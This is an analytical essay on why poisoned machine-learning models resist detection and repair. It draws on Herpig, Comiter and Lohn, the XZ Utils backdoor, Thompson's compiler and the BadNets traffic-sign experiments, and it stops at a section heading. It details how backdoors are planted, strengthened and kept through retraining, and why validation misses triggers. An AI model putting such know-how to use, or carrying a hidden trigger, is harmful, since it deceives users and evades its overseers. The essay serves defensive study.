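# Why poisoned machine-learning systems are hard to detect and repair after deployment

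## The argument and the terms it uses

Poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system before it goes into use. The attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The tampering can be crude, such as swapping the labels on a set of photographs, or so slight that a person looking at the altered files sees nothing wrong. Either way, the flaw becomes part of the finished model and remains there when the model is used in a car, a hospital's software or another developer's product.

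Around 2019, several policy researchers began to argue that such a flaw is harder to notice and remove than a compromise of ordinary software. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Herpig (2019) warned that an attack that goes unnoticed during training might stay hidden "for a very long time".

### How training puts a flaw into a model

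A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs of road signs into "stop sign" and "speed limit". Instead of writing rules for the sorting, the developer gathers examples, people label them, and a training algorithm uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Lohn (2020) puts the number of weights anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

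The algorithm works in a loop. The model takes an example x and, with its current weights w, produces an output f(x; w). A loss function L compares this output with the label y and returns a number that is large when the two disagree. The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∇L(f(x; w), y)

∇L is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving the change in the loss for a small change in that weight, and η is a small step size. After many rounds, the weights reflect whatever regularities in the examples help predict the labels. For a stop sign, Comiter mentions large areas of red and the shapes of the four letters in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. But y in the formula is the label in the file, whether or not it is correct, and the procedure does not distinguish regularities the developer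 wants from ones an attacker has put there. Comiter adds that in many systems the model has no other source of knowledge for checking the dataset, though some commercial products surround the model with hand-built rules.

A language model is trained in the same kind of loop, run on text. The input is a passage and the correct answer is the word, or piece of a word, that comes next, so the labels come from the text itself. The first and largest stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant or agent, using example answers, preference data (judgements about which of two answers is better) or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. An attacker can try to slip material into any of these stages.

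Few developers go through all of this themselves. Anyone can download, inspect and run the weights of an open-weight model. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes how developers take a pretrained model that someone else has published and adapt it with a little retraining. Retraining means training a model again on new or changed data, either from scratch or from its current weights. A developer who starts from someone else's weights inherits any flaws in them.

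### Poisoned models and deceived models

Much of the research on attacks against machine learning concerns evasion, or input attacks, rather than poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker deceives a finished, sound model with a crafted input, which researchers call an adversarial example. In a demonstration in Lohn's primer, a common image classifier labelled a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown, as a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. Lohn then made a series of small changes to the picture that a person would hardly notice, without altering the classifier or its training data, and the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence.

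An evasion attacker finds a weakness that training left by accident, while a poisoning attacker creates one. The distinction matters for repair because a developer who finds the cause of the poisoning in a model's history can in principle remove it and retrain, whereas the triceratops example has no comparable event behind it.

Poisoning itself does different kinds of damage, and they differ a good deal in how easily a tester would catch them.

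*General degradation* makes the model perform worse on all kinds of input. An attacker might do this to destroy trust in a system, which Herpig lists as an aim, or to get the system switched off. It is the easiest kind to notice because it lowers clean accuracy (the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly), which developers routinely measure.

A *targeted error* affects only certain inputs. In Comiter's toy example, a face-recognition lock should admit Alice and reject Bob. An attacker replaces some of the training pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob, and the lock lets Bob in. An attacker can also cause a targeted error without inserting anything false. In Herpig's hypothetical case, someone deletes every photograph of a blue-eyed person from a collection of criminals' faces, and the resulting system lets blue-eyed criminals through. The labels can be correct too. Lohn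 cites an experiment in which researchers made almost invisible changes to correctly labelled pictures of frogs, which caused the model to mistake planes for frogs. A targeted error may barely change the overall clean accuracy, but Bob's face is an ordinary input, so a tester who thinks of trying it will find the fault.

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Herpig (2020), in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, imagines a fleet of autonomous cars whose image classifier works properly until a camera picks up a speed-limit sign reading "42", which does not normally exist. The classifier labels it a stop sign and the cars brake hard. In an experiment that Lohn reports, the triggers were the letter combinations "cf" and "bb", which controlled whether a language system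 rated a review as positive or negative.

Evaluating a backdoor requires measuring both clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. A model can score very well on both, in which case clean accuracy gives no warning of the backdoor. A tester could search for the trigger by trial and error, but the difficulty depends on what the trigger might be. The English alphabet allows only 676 two-letter combinations, but a vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and a trigger can also be a pair of glasses or a pattern of noise in a recording.

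A backdoor blurs the line between poisoning and evasion, because the attacker must still get the trigger into an input after deployment. The glasses, for example, can fool an unpoisoned face-recognition system through its accidental weaknesses, or activate a backdoor in a poisoned one. An observer may be unable to tell which has happened.

### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the case for saying that poisoned models outlast compromised software runs as follows.

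1. The harmful outputs of a poisoned model are hard to separate from legitimate outputs and from honest mistakes.
2. Nobody can read the cause off the model.
3. Operators replace deployed models rarely, and some systems have no update channel, that is, no route by which the maker can replace the software or the model in a system already in use.
4. Retraining on the same data keeps the flaw or strengthens it.

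Therefore a poisoned system stays in use longer than compromised software does.

Most of this argument appears in a single paragraph of Herpig's 2019 paper, which lists the difficulty of spotting anomalies, the lack of explainability, the rarity of retraining and the danger of reusing poisoned data. The point about update channels comes later in the paper. Comiter and Lohn support parts of the argument, but their most quotable sentences are sometimes misleading about which parts.

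Herpig argues that a model's output can be "valid", meaning that it follows properly from the training, and still be objectively wrong because the training data were biased. An observer therefore cannot tell from a wrong output whether an attacker caused it. His 2020 paper gives the hypothetical example of an aid for judges that someone has manipulated to recommend longer sentences for one minority. By the time anyone notices, Herpig writes, it may be impossible to determine whether the cause was an attack, a bias or some other mistake in development.

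Step 1 combines the difficulty of recognizing that an output is harmful with the difficulty of recognizing that somebody intended the harm. A court that discovers the pattern in its sentencing aid has reason to stop using the aid, whoever caused the pattern. The lack of proof of intent mostly hampers the search for the culprit and the bad data. Step 1 therefore depends mainly on the first difficulty, which varies enormously with the task. People would notice at once if a car braked at an empty crossroads. They may not notice false medical advice in fluent prose, so the medical language models that researchers trained on false health claims are the strongest test of step 1.

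An attacker can also cause harm only rarely. Comiter expects a military adversary to save a planted flaw for extremely important occasions, so that the system shows no sign of trouble until the most serious breach has already happened. He concedes that the same problem is inherent in traditional cyberattacks. Step 1 alone therefore does not set poisoned models apart from compromised software.

The difference has to come largely from step 2. Explainability is the ability to say why a model gave a particular output, in terms a person can check. Comiter found it lacking in neural networks, the type of model behind most current systems. Developers know a network's inputs and outputs but not exactly what happens in between. He concludes that it is therefore "difficult if not impossible" to tell whether a model is under attack or just performing badly. Decision trees and regression models are much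 easier to understand, he notes, but they generally perform less well.

Lohn's 2021 paper suggests that someone who downloads a pretrained model is in an even worse position than someone with a poisoned dataset, who can at least search the data. The model's publisher may withhold the training data or release a clean dataset that wasn't used to train the model, leaving the user with only the weights to examine.

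Even with the right dataset, finding the poisoned samples can be laborious. Comiter remarks that datasets routinely contain millions of samples. Suppose that a dataset of one million items includes 100 poisoned ones, and that a detector catches all 100 but has a false positive rate of 1 percent, meaning that it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless items. It will flag about 10,000 harmless items, so only about one in a hundred flagged items will be poisoned.

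Step 2 is nevertheless weaker than it sounds, because an investigator can sometimes find evidence of an attack outside the model. Comiter says attacks can be detected by watching for intrusions into the computers that hold the datasets and models, and by analysing the system's performance whenever something looks suspicious. Herpig asks for tamper-proof logs for similar reasons. An attacker who broke into a server may have left traces that any competent security team can read. These measures do little against an attacker who never broke in and instead published a poisoned text or image for others to collect.

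It is also an open question how unreadable the weights are. The traffic-sign classifier with a hidden trigger shows the problem on a small scale. The American research programme TrojAI tested it on a large scale by having teams search image classifiers for triggers that the organisers had planted. Work from 2026 on poisoned language models and coding agents tests steps 1 and 2 on much larger systems than Comiter or Lohn had in mind.

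Makers of conventional software send out updates regularly, but Herpig argues that a machine-learning model may be updated only infrequently or never; it may have no direct update channel, or its operator may depend on a third party for the repair. According to the fifth chapter of his 2020 paper, developers repairing a model have to rebuild it from scratch with new or changed data, which can mean repeating several stages of collection and training. They must then verify that the new model has neither the old flaw nor a new one, and deploy it. Until then, Herpig writes, the original application "will have to remain live and vulnerable in its environment".

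"Have to" is too strong. An operator can switch a system off or temporarily put a person in charge of its decisions, and Comiter expects that operators may have to shut down systems built on compromised data until they can retrain them. Whether they can do without a system that long depends on what it does. Herpig's argument also doesn't need "from scratch", since the same paper lists a "neural cleanse" of a backdoored network as an alternative to retraining on corrected data.

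Comiter and Lohn both say that weaknesses in machine learning resist patching, but neither claim is specific to poisoning, so neither gives step 3 clear further support. Comiter says the problems cannot be "fixed" or "patched" because an attacker can fool even a model trained to exacting standards on uncompromised data, which is a form of evasion. He is less pessimistic about poisoning, and advises the military to replace or retrain compromised systems immediately. Lohn's 2020 statement that such vulnerabilities "often cannot be patched the way traditional software can" covers attacks of every kind. He also notes that some models continue to train while in use and others stay frozen after deployment.

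The remaining part of step 3 is a claim about maintenance that holds for only some systems. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it in one place, but a model inside a vehicle or a weapon is harder to reach. How far the claim holds depends on what retraining costs and which update channels exist.

If developers fail to recognise poisoned data and use them again in retraining, the update may "perpetuate rather than patch" the flaw, in Herpig's words. This reasoning seems sound, because the same examples put through the same procedure will tend to produce the same regularities. But it applies only while the bad data remain undetected, so any weakness in steps 1 and 2 also weakens this one.

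For retraining to make things worse, the model's own outputs must also have a route back into its training data. In Herpig's example of a sentencing aid, the longer sentences enter the records used to train the next version, which reinforces the bias. Models that learn while in use are open to a related attack. Herpig describes a security program that learns what normal traffic on a company's network looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual, such as every computer starting up at four on a Saturday morning. An attacker who switches on a few more machines each Saturday can use the program's frequent updates to gradually train it to treat this as normal. Spam filters, which learn from the mail they receive, and models trained on other models' outputs are the cases that test step 4.

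Lohn goes further than Herpig, reporting that users could retrain a language system backdoored with the "cf" and "bb" triggers on *new* data and the backdoor would still work. If this held generally, a clean dataset would not be enough to repair a system, and the argument would be considerably stronger than in its original form. Experiments that poison language models in pretraining and then train them on clean data show how far it holds.

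### The difference that cuts the other way

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that CSET and a Stanford programme held in July 2022 with security practitioners, academics, lawyers and officials. It lists four differences between vulnerabilities in AI systems and those in traditional software, three of which fit the argument well.

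AI vulnerabilities generally arise from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers therefore find them hard to predict before the model is fully trained, and they cannot test every input a user might give it. A patch may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its ordinary work, or may not be feasible at all. The paper predicts that developers will therefore be more likely to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online and reduce the consequences instead of removing the cause. Herpig reaches the conclusion by a somewhat different route, since on his account the flaw persists largely because nobody has noticed it. It is also deeply uncertain what counts as a vulnerability in the first place. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may or may not be attacking it.

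The remaining difference has the opposite effect. When an organisation continuously trains its models on new data, vulnerabilities may be "highly ephemeral", because an attack that works now may fail a week later, once the weights have changed. Similarly, when an organisation adapts a central model separately on many devices, an attack on one version may not work on the others.

Musser and colleagues are writing about AI vulnerabilities of all kinds, and their observation fits evasion best. If it were true of poisoning in general, steps 3 and 4 would fail for every system under continuous training. An adversarial example exploits accidental features of one set of weights, and new weights have different ones. But a model trains again at every round on any poisoned example that remains in its data. If the example drops out of the data, its effect may well fade, unless the backdoor is the durable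 kind that Lohn describes. Continuous training therefore shortens the life of a planted flaw under some conditions and prolongs it under others, and only experiments can settle which. Musser and colleagues add that repairs, too, may not transfer across versions, so an operator with thousands of locally adapted copies may have to check each of them.

The conclusion compares how long compromised models and compromised software stay in use. This time is the sum of three periods: the time until somebody notices, the time it takes to trace the cause, and the time until a repaired version has reached every user. The argument requires the sum to be larger for models, but for software the first period alone can be very long. Lohn recounts how attackers altered the code of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, in two places. One change added a secret password, which went unnoticed for two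 years because it resembled the debugging code that programmers often leave behind. The other interfered with the generation of a random number and allowed the attackers to decrypt sensitive traffic. Once the changes were discovered, however, it was possible to explain in a sentence what each one did, which according to step 2 cannot be done for a neural network.

Most of the evidence on poisoned models comes from experiments, whereas for software there are real, dated incidents, such as the backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils. Herpig's examples of a fleet of cars and a sentencing aid are hypothetical, and Musser and colleagues observed in 2023 that attacks on machine learning had so far occurred mostly in research settings.

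## A conventional backdoor for comparison: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free file-compression package included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In March 2024 a programmer discovered that two releases of its library, liblzma, contained a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. As with a poisoned pretrained model, the flaw came from the supplier, since the project's real maintainer had distributed these releases through the normal channel.

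### How the backdoor got in

Lasse Collin had maintained the package for well over a decade as an unpaid hobby. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, dates the attacker's first appearance to 29 October 2021, when someone calling himself Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to the project's mailing list. He then sent more patches that seem fine even in retrospect. From April 2022 two other correspondents, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand the project over. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might soon have a bigger role. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fakes, since many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else. By the end of December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and on 18 March 2023 he published his first release,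 version 5.4.2.

Jia Tan added the backdoor almost a year later, in two pieces. The first was a scrambled copy of the malicious program, hidden in files he added to the project's test data on 23 February 2024. These files did nothing on their own. A compression library needs test files, including deliberately damaged ones, and reviewers rarely look at them closely because they contain no readable text. The second piece was an altered script that unpacked the program and inserted it into the library during the build, the step in which a computer turns source code into a working program. Jia Tan kept this script out of the public code repository, where other programmers could follow his changes, and put it only in the release archive of version 5.6.0, which he published on 24 February. Such archives routinely contain build scripts that the repository lacks, so the extra file was not suspicious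 in itself.

The backdoor targeted a different program, the server software for SSH, which is the usual way to log in to a Linux machine remotely. SSH does not normally use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions (organisations that package Linux for users) had modified it so that it loaded the library indirectly. On those systems, the backdoor diverted a function that SSH calls when checking a login key. Someone with the attacker's secret key could hide commands in a login attempt, while everyone else's logins worked as before. The secret key worked like the trigger in a poisoned model, and no tester could have guessed it.

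### Half a second

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that SSH logins used a lot of processor time on machines running Debian's unstable branch, which had added version 5.6.0 on 26 February. He also saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a rejected login took 0.299 seconds before the library was compromised and 0.807 seconds after. He recorded the processor's steps with and without the backdoor active and looked for the point where the two runs diverged. The malicious code caused the delay by searching through tables of function names in memory.

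The attacker had tried to make the backdoor hard to investigate. It stayed inactive in some debugging environments, and the script installed it only during builds of Debian or Red Hat style packages, which Freund thought was meant to make the problem hard to reproduce. He first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's copy. He then found that the project's own release archives contained a line of a build script that was missing from its repository.

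Freund alerted Debian on 27 March according to Red Hat, the company behind the Fedora distribution, or on 28 March according to Cox. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0 and 20 days after that of 5.6.1, which contained an updated backdoor. By then Debian had already gone back to the 5.4.5 code, and 48 organisations were coordinating their response. The US cybersecurity agency CISA named the two affected versions in *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024) and recommended returning to an uncompromised version such as 5.4.6. Red Hat reinstalled all its own machines that had run affected versions of Fedora. Collin published clean releases on 29 May.

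The two backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux, so few people had anything to repair. Their quick withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how long a widespread backdoor would take to remove.

### What the repair depended on, and whether models have it

First, investigators could read the code, although this helped only once they knew where to look. Jones (2024), a Red Hat developer who had dealt with the package for Fedora, thought it very unlikely that his team would have found the problem even after days of inspecting the archive. Slow logins gave Freund a starting point. From there he could trace the program instruction by instruction to the function that the backdoor diverted, even though, as he noted, he was not a security researcher.

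Someone who has a model's weights can also record every number that passes through it. But an ordinary image classifier performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, whether or not the trigger is present, and has no separate code that runs only for the attacker. Freund's method would therefore reveal no branch in the sequence of operations and no extra half second like the one that exposed the XZ backdoor. The intermediate numbers do change with the input, so an investigator who already suspects a particular trigger can compare them with and without it, but one who doesn't has no such delay to prompt a search. This supports step 2 of the argument, that nobody can identify the cause by inspecting the model.

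Exact comparison also helped investigators. The release archive contained a build script that the repository lacked. Other scripts were missing from the repository for legitimate reasons, but this one had a line absent from the standard copy, and that line started the installation of the backdoor. Investigators can compare two versions of a model just as exactly by subtracting one set of weights from the other. But ordinary retraining changes almost every weight slightly, so the list of differences may be as long as the model, and nothing in it distinguishes changes caused by poisoning from those caused by legitimate training.

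A quicker comparison uses a hash, a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and if the procedure is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If a publisher posts the hash of its weights, a user can check that nobody swapped or altered them on the way. But weights trained on poisoned data will also match their published hash, so a match doesn't show what the model learned.

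A digital signature adds evidence of who issued a file, but XZ shows how little protection that can give. Both of the bad archives had genuine signatures. Collin states on the project's website (Tukaani, 2024) that Jia Tan created and signed them.

Hashes can also help find copies of a file already known to be bad. Red Hat looked up the injected code's hash in VirusTotal, a shared malware database, and got no result because nobody had reported it yet. This use is limited for a poisoned model even after discovery, because one more round of training changes the hash and may leave the backdoor working.

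A stronger check for software is to rebuild the program from its source and see whether the result matches the released version. The equivalent for a model is to train it again from the same data, code and random starting values. This takes as much computation as the original training, and small differences in rounding between runs can lead to different weights. Even a perfect match would prove only that the weights came from those data. Retraining could reveal that an attacker had altered the finished weights, but it would reproduce the effect of any poisoned examples in the data.

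Going back to a known good version transfers to models much better. A developer who has kept a model's old weights can put them back into use. The difficulty is knowing which version is good, and people disagreed about that even for XZ. Collin's last release before the attack was 5.4.1, so Jia Tan had presumably built both 5.4.5 and 5.4.6 himself. Less than an hour after Freund's message appeared, Liguori (2024) warned against trusting even older archives from the project's site, although Collin later stated that every archive he had signed was his own work. Contributors to the programming language Julia offered the still older version 5.2.5 in *PSA*, a thread on their forum. That version contained nothing by Jia Tan but needed a patch for an older security flaw.

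Reviewers could settle doubts about earlier changes to XZ by reading them, and Collin published review notes on the day of the clean releases. Earlier versions of a poisoned model are harder to check. If several generations were trained on the same dataset, the bad examples may have been in the training data for all of them, and the developer can't tell from the old weights whether they were.

The backdoor also received a public identifier, CVE-2024-3094, in the industry's catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Red Hat explains that the catalogue had traditionally excluded malware, but this backdoor was an exception, partly because the malicious code was in specific named versions and everyone needed a common name for it. An authority could in principle assign an identifier to a poisoned model too. The identifier would be less useful for models derived from it, because a developer who adapts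 published weights produces a different file, often under a different name.

Finally, package managers, which install and update software from a distributor's collection, delivered the repair. They normally replace a version only with a higher one, so Debian labelled its rollback "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1" to make affected machines install the older code as an update. A model on its maker's own servers is at least as easy to replace, but weights that others have downloaded usually stay unchanged until someone decides to fetch new ones.

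This route can miss copies of software too. In August 2025, more than sixteen months after the disclosure, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported that Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made software bundles called images, still held over 35 that contained the backdoor. Twelve were Debian's own, and other developers had built images on top of these. Binarly, which sells scanning tools, asked Debian's maintainers to remove theirs, but the images stayed up. The danger was modest, since an attacker would need the secret key and network access to a copy with SSH running. Binarly could find the copies because they all contained the same recognisable change to the library's code. When developers retrain copies of a model, each copy ends up with different weights, so a scanner has no such fixed pattern to search for.

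### Missed symptoms and slow patching

Software does much less well before anyone suspects an attack. Freund caught the backdoor because it was slow, which was a flaw in the attacker's work. Other people had already seen a symptom, Valgrind errors that appeared on Red Hat's distributions from 4 March. Jones recounts that his team took them for an ordinary bug and reported them to Jia Tan, who made them disappear in version 5.6.1. These experienced engineers made the same mistake with conventional code that Step 1 describes for poisoned models, where people take the effects of an attack for honest errors. For the upcoming Fedora 40, the team worked around the errors by switching off a feature that the backdoor happened to need. This disabled the backdoor without their knowing it existed, and Jones writes that they "got lucky".

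Readable code also doesn't guarantee that people will find a flaw early. A severe accidental flaw in Log4j, a widely used component that records what a program is doing, went unnoticed from 2013 until November 2021, although anyone could inspect the source code.

Organisations can take a long time to fix even a known flaw that has a patch available. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the telecommunications company Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a vulnerability, up from 32 days the year before. That is longer than the time between the XZ backdoor's release and its disclosure. The data cover some 13,000 organisations, mostly in 2025. These organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38 percent.

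The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 percent of instances of these exploited flaws were still open 28 days after CISA listed them. About 9 percent, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of repair in the near future. Abbasi's median time from detection to closure is 9 days, compared with Verizon's 43, apparently because he counts individual instances and Verizon counts the time to a complete fix. Qualys sells tools for this work and benefits if manual patching looks hopeless, but Verizon also blames the growing number of flaws.

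These figures are for accidental flaws, and operators might respond faster to a known backdoor. The figures still weaken the contrast in step 3 between models and regularly updated software, because many operators leave updates uninstalled for weeks or longer.

### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

The fourth step of the argument, that retraining can renew the flaw, has a precedent in software that long predates concern about poisoned models. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He starts from the fact that a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, must itself be compiled. The C compiler was written in C, so each new version had to be compiled with an existing one.

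Thompson first altered the compiler's source so that it recognised the Unix login program and secretly added a password of his own to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations when compiling it. He could then compile this version once, install the result and delete both alterations from the source. From then on, anybody who rebuilt the compiler from its clean source would get a compromised compiler that added the password to every new login program, with no trace in any source code.

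Thompson compared the mechanism to learning. To add a new symbol, he explained, a programmer must "train" the compiler once by giving the symbol's numerical code. After that, the source can define the symbol by referring to the symbol itself, because the working compiler already contains the code.

A developer who retrains a poisoned model from its current weights faces much the same problem as a user of Thompson's compiler, because the compromised product helps make its replacement. Training from scratch on clean data avoids this, provided that the old model did not help produce or select the data. Thompson's backdoor is harder to detect in one respect, because the compiler's source code contains no trace of it, while poisoned examples remain in the dataset where someone could find them.

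The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later worked out a way to test a compiler for tampering by using a second, unrelated compiler. The investigator uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's clean source, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final output should match it bit for bit, provided that compilation always gives the same output for the same input. This test does not carry over to models, because two untampered training runs that start from different random values end with different weights, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

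## A traffic-sign classifier with a hidden trigger

The best-known early demonstration of a backdoor in a neural network used road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier that recognised most stop signs correctly but labelled those with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. Their network is small compared with current models, but they measured both its accuracy on clean images and the attack's success rate, and they retrained it to see whether the backdoor would survive.

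In their scenario, a user who lacks the computing power to train a network pays someone else to do it, or downloads a finished one. The user keeps back a validation set of labelled images that the trainer never sees, and accepts the network only if it classifies enough of them correctly. The trainer, who is the attacker, controls the data and the training procedure but must deliver a network with the layout the user specified, so the backdoor has to fit into the weights. He is in a stronger position than someone who slips pictures into another person's dataset, because nobody else looks at the training data.

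### How the backdoor got into the weights

Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and changed the label, for example from 1 to 5. They did this for all 90 pairs of digits. An unpoisoned network misclassified 0.5 percent of ordinary digits, and the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher. When the bright pixel was present, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91 percent of the time.

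Road signs are harder to classify because they appear in photographs at many sizes and angles. The dataset contained 8,612 images of American signs in three groups: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The network was a Faster R-CNN, a leading design at the time, which picks out regions of a photograph that may contain a sign and then classifies each region. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, placed near the bottom of the sign. In other runs it was a small picture of a bomb or a flower.

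The researchers digitally pasted the trigger, a yellow square, into copies of the training photographs and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The original stop-sign photographs kept their correct label. Training could therefore lower the loss on both kinds of example only by making the model's output depend on the square.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg put the square on every stop sign in the training set, according to a shorter workshop version of their paper, but neither version gives the poisoned share of the whole dataset. For the digits, the smallest share they reported, 10 percent, was enough. Some later attacks need less. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti as one of its triggers against vision-language models, which take images and text as input. With poisoned shares of 2.5, 5 and 10 percent, the attack succeeded on average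 86.67 percent of the time on the smaller of two models and 90 percent on the larger.

The road-sign networks gave these results:

| Network | Ordinary signs classified correctly | Ordinary speed-limit signs classified correctly | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
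| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

With the yellow square trigger, overall clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, by as much as 12 points with the bomb trigger. A careful user might have noticed this larger drop, but only if they knew what accuracy to expect, and someone who has outsourced the training has no unpoisoned network for comparison.

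The loss doesn't seem to be essential to the attack either. Gu and colleagues later published code with results from a slightly different split between training and test images. In those results, the backdoored networks correctly classified 82.1 to 84.1 percent of speed-limit signs, compared with 83.3 percent for the clean network, and the triggers worked 90.9 to 92.1 percent of the time. The clean network mistook fewer than 1.5 percent of the same altered stop signs for speed-limit signs, so the errors came from the training, not from the sticker hiding part of the sign.

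In a second version of the attack, the trigger was meant to produce any wrong label on any sign. The backdoored network correctly classified only 1.3 percent of the signs with a yellow square, compared with 82.0 percent for the unpoisoned network. This version reduced clean accuracy more than the first did, from 90.0 to 86.4 percent.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This showed that a backdoor trained on digitally altered pictures can respond to a real object, but one photograph is little evidence of how reliably it does so.

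The backdoor was partly visible in the network's internal activity. The researchers recorded the activity of the units in the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers pick out visual patterns such as edges and shapes), averaged it separately over clean images and images with the trigger, and subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of units were active only when the trigger was present. This qualifies step 2 of the argument, but only for someone who already knows the trigger. Searching a network for an unknown trigger is much harder, and the TrojAI programme took up that problem. Gu and colleagues suggested inspecting any part of a network that stays inactive throughout validation, although an unpoisoned network may also have parts that a particular set of test images never activates.

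### Retraining for Swedish signs

In their second experiment, the researchers simulated a user who downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs. They left the convolutional layers unchanged and trained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs, a common way to save computation when the old and new tasks are similar. The Swedish dataset had five categories instead of three, and the researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger lowered accuracy, regardless of which wrong labels the network produced.

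| Origin of the Swedish network | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoor strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoor strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The average 25 percent drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract is for a strengthened backdoor. The attacker multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting units by 20 before publishing the network. Its accuracy on signs with the trigger was 45.1 percent, about 25 points below the unpoisoned network's 70.2 percent. The ordinary backdoor caused a drop of 13.3 points, from 74.9 to 61.6 percent. Strengthening the backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean signs, which increases the risk that the user will reject the network.

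The backdoor survived retraining, but the test was mild because the user left the layers containing the trigger-detecting units unchanged. The new layers learned only from clean pictures, in which those units were inactive, so the training did not correct the response to them. The experiment therefore supports step 4, that retraining can keep the flaw, only for users who retrain part of a network. Experiments that continue training poisoned language models on clean data test whether a backdoor also survives when all the weights can change.

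Users at the time had little protection against downloading such a network. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection of pretrained networks. Of 27 model pages, 20 listed no hash with which to check the download. One popular network had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. Keras, a widely used tool, listed hashes but had a bug that stopped it from checking them, so it still loaded a network after the researchers replaced its hash with zeros. Even a working check would have caught only files that someone had swapped.

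### Why a test set contains no trigger

Validation could reveal the backdoor only if the trigger happened to be in the test set. Let p be the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger by chance, and n the number of inputs in the test set. If the inputs are independent, the probability that none of them contains the trigger is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, the probability that a test set of 10,000 images contains no triggers is (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99. The tester would need about three million different images for a 95 percent chance of including at least one trigger, and rerunning the same 10,000 would not raise that chance.

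One triggered image would also be unlikely to attract attention. A classifier with 90 percent accuracy makes about 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 images, and a single stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign would look like one more. This is consistent with step 1 of the argument, that people mistake the effects of an attack for ordinary errors. An attack is harder to hide in a more accurate classifier, because each mistake stands out more.

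The attacker has good reason to choose a rare trigger, because one that appears in ordinary inputs could reveal the attack without any testing. In the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner of the image was always dark in the original data, so that the backdoor would never go off by accident. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* reports an average false positive rate of 0.19 percent for its smaller model. If this is the share of ordinary inputs that set off the planted behaviour, a system handling a million such inputs a day would misbehave 1,900 times. The reported rate for the larger model was zero.

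A tester could also look for a backdoor by putting stickers on signs. The yellow square triggered the backdoor about nine times in ten, so a few photographs of signs with the right sticker would expose it. But the journal version of *BadNets* reports that the attack succeeded with every sticker the researchers tried, so the tester would have to guess which one the attacker had chosen.

### Triggers outside the laboratory

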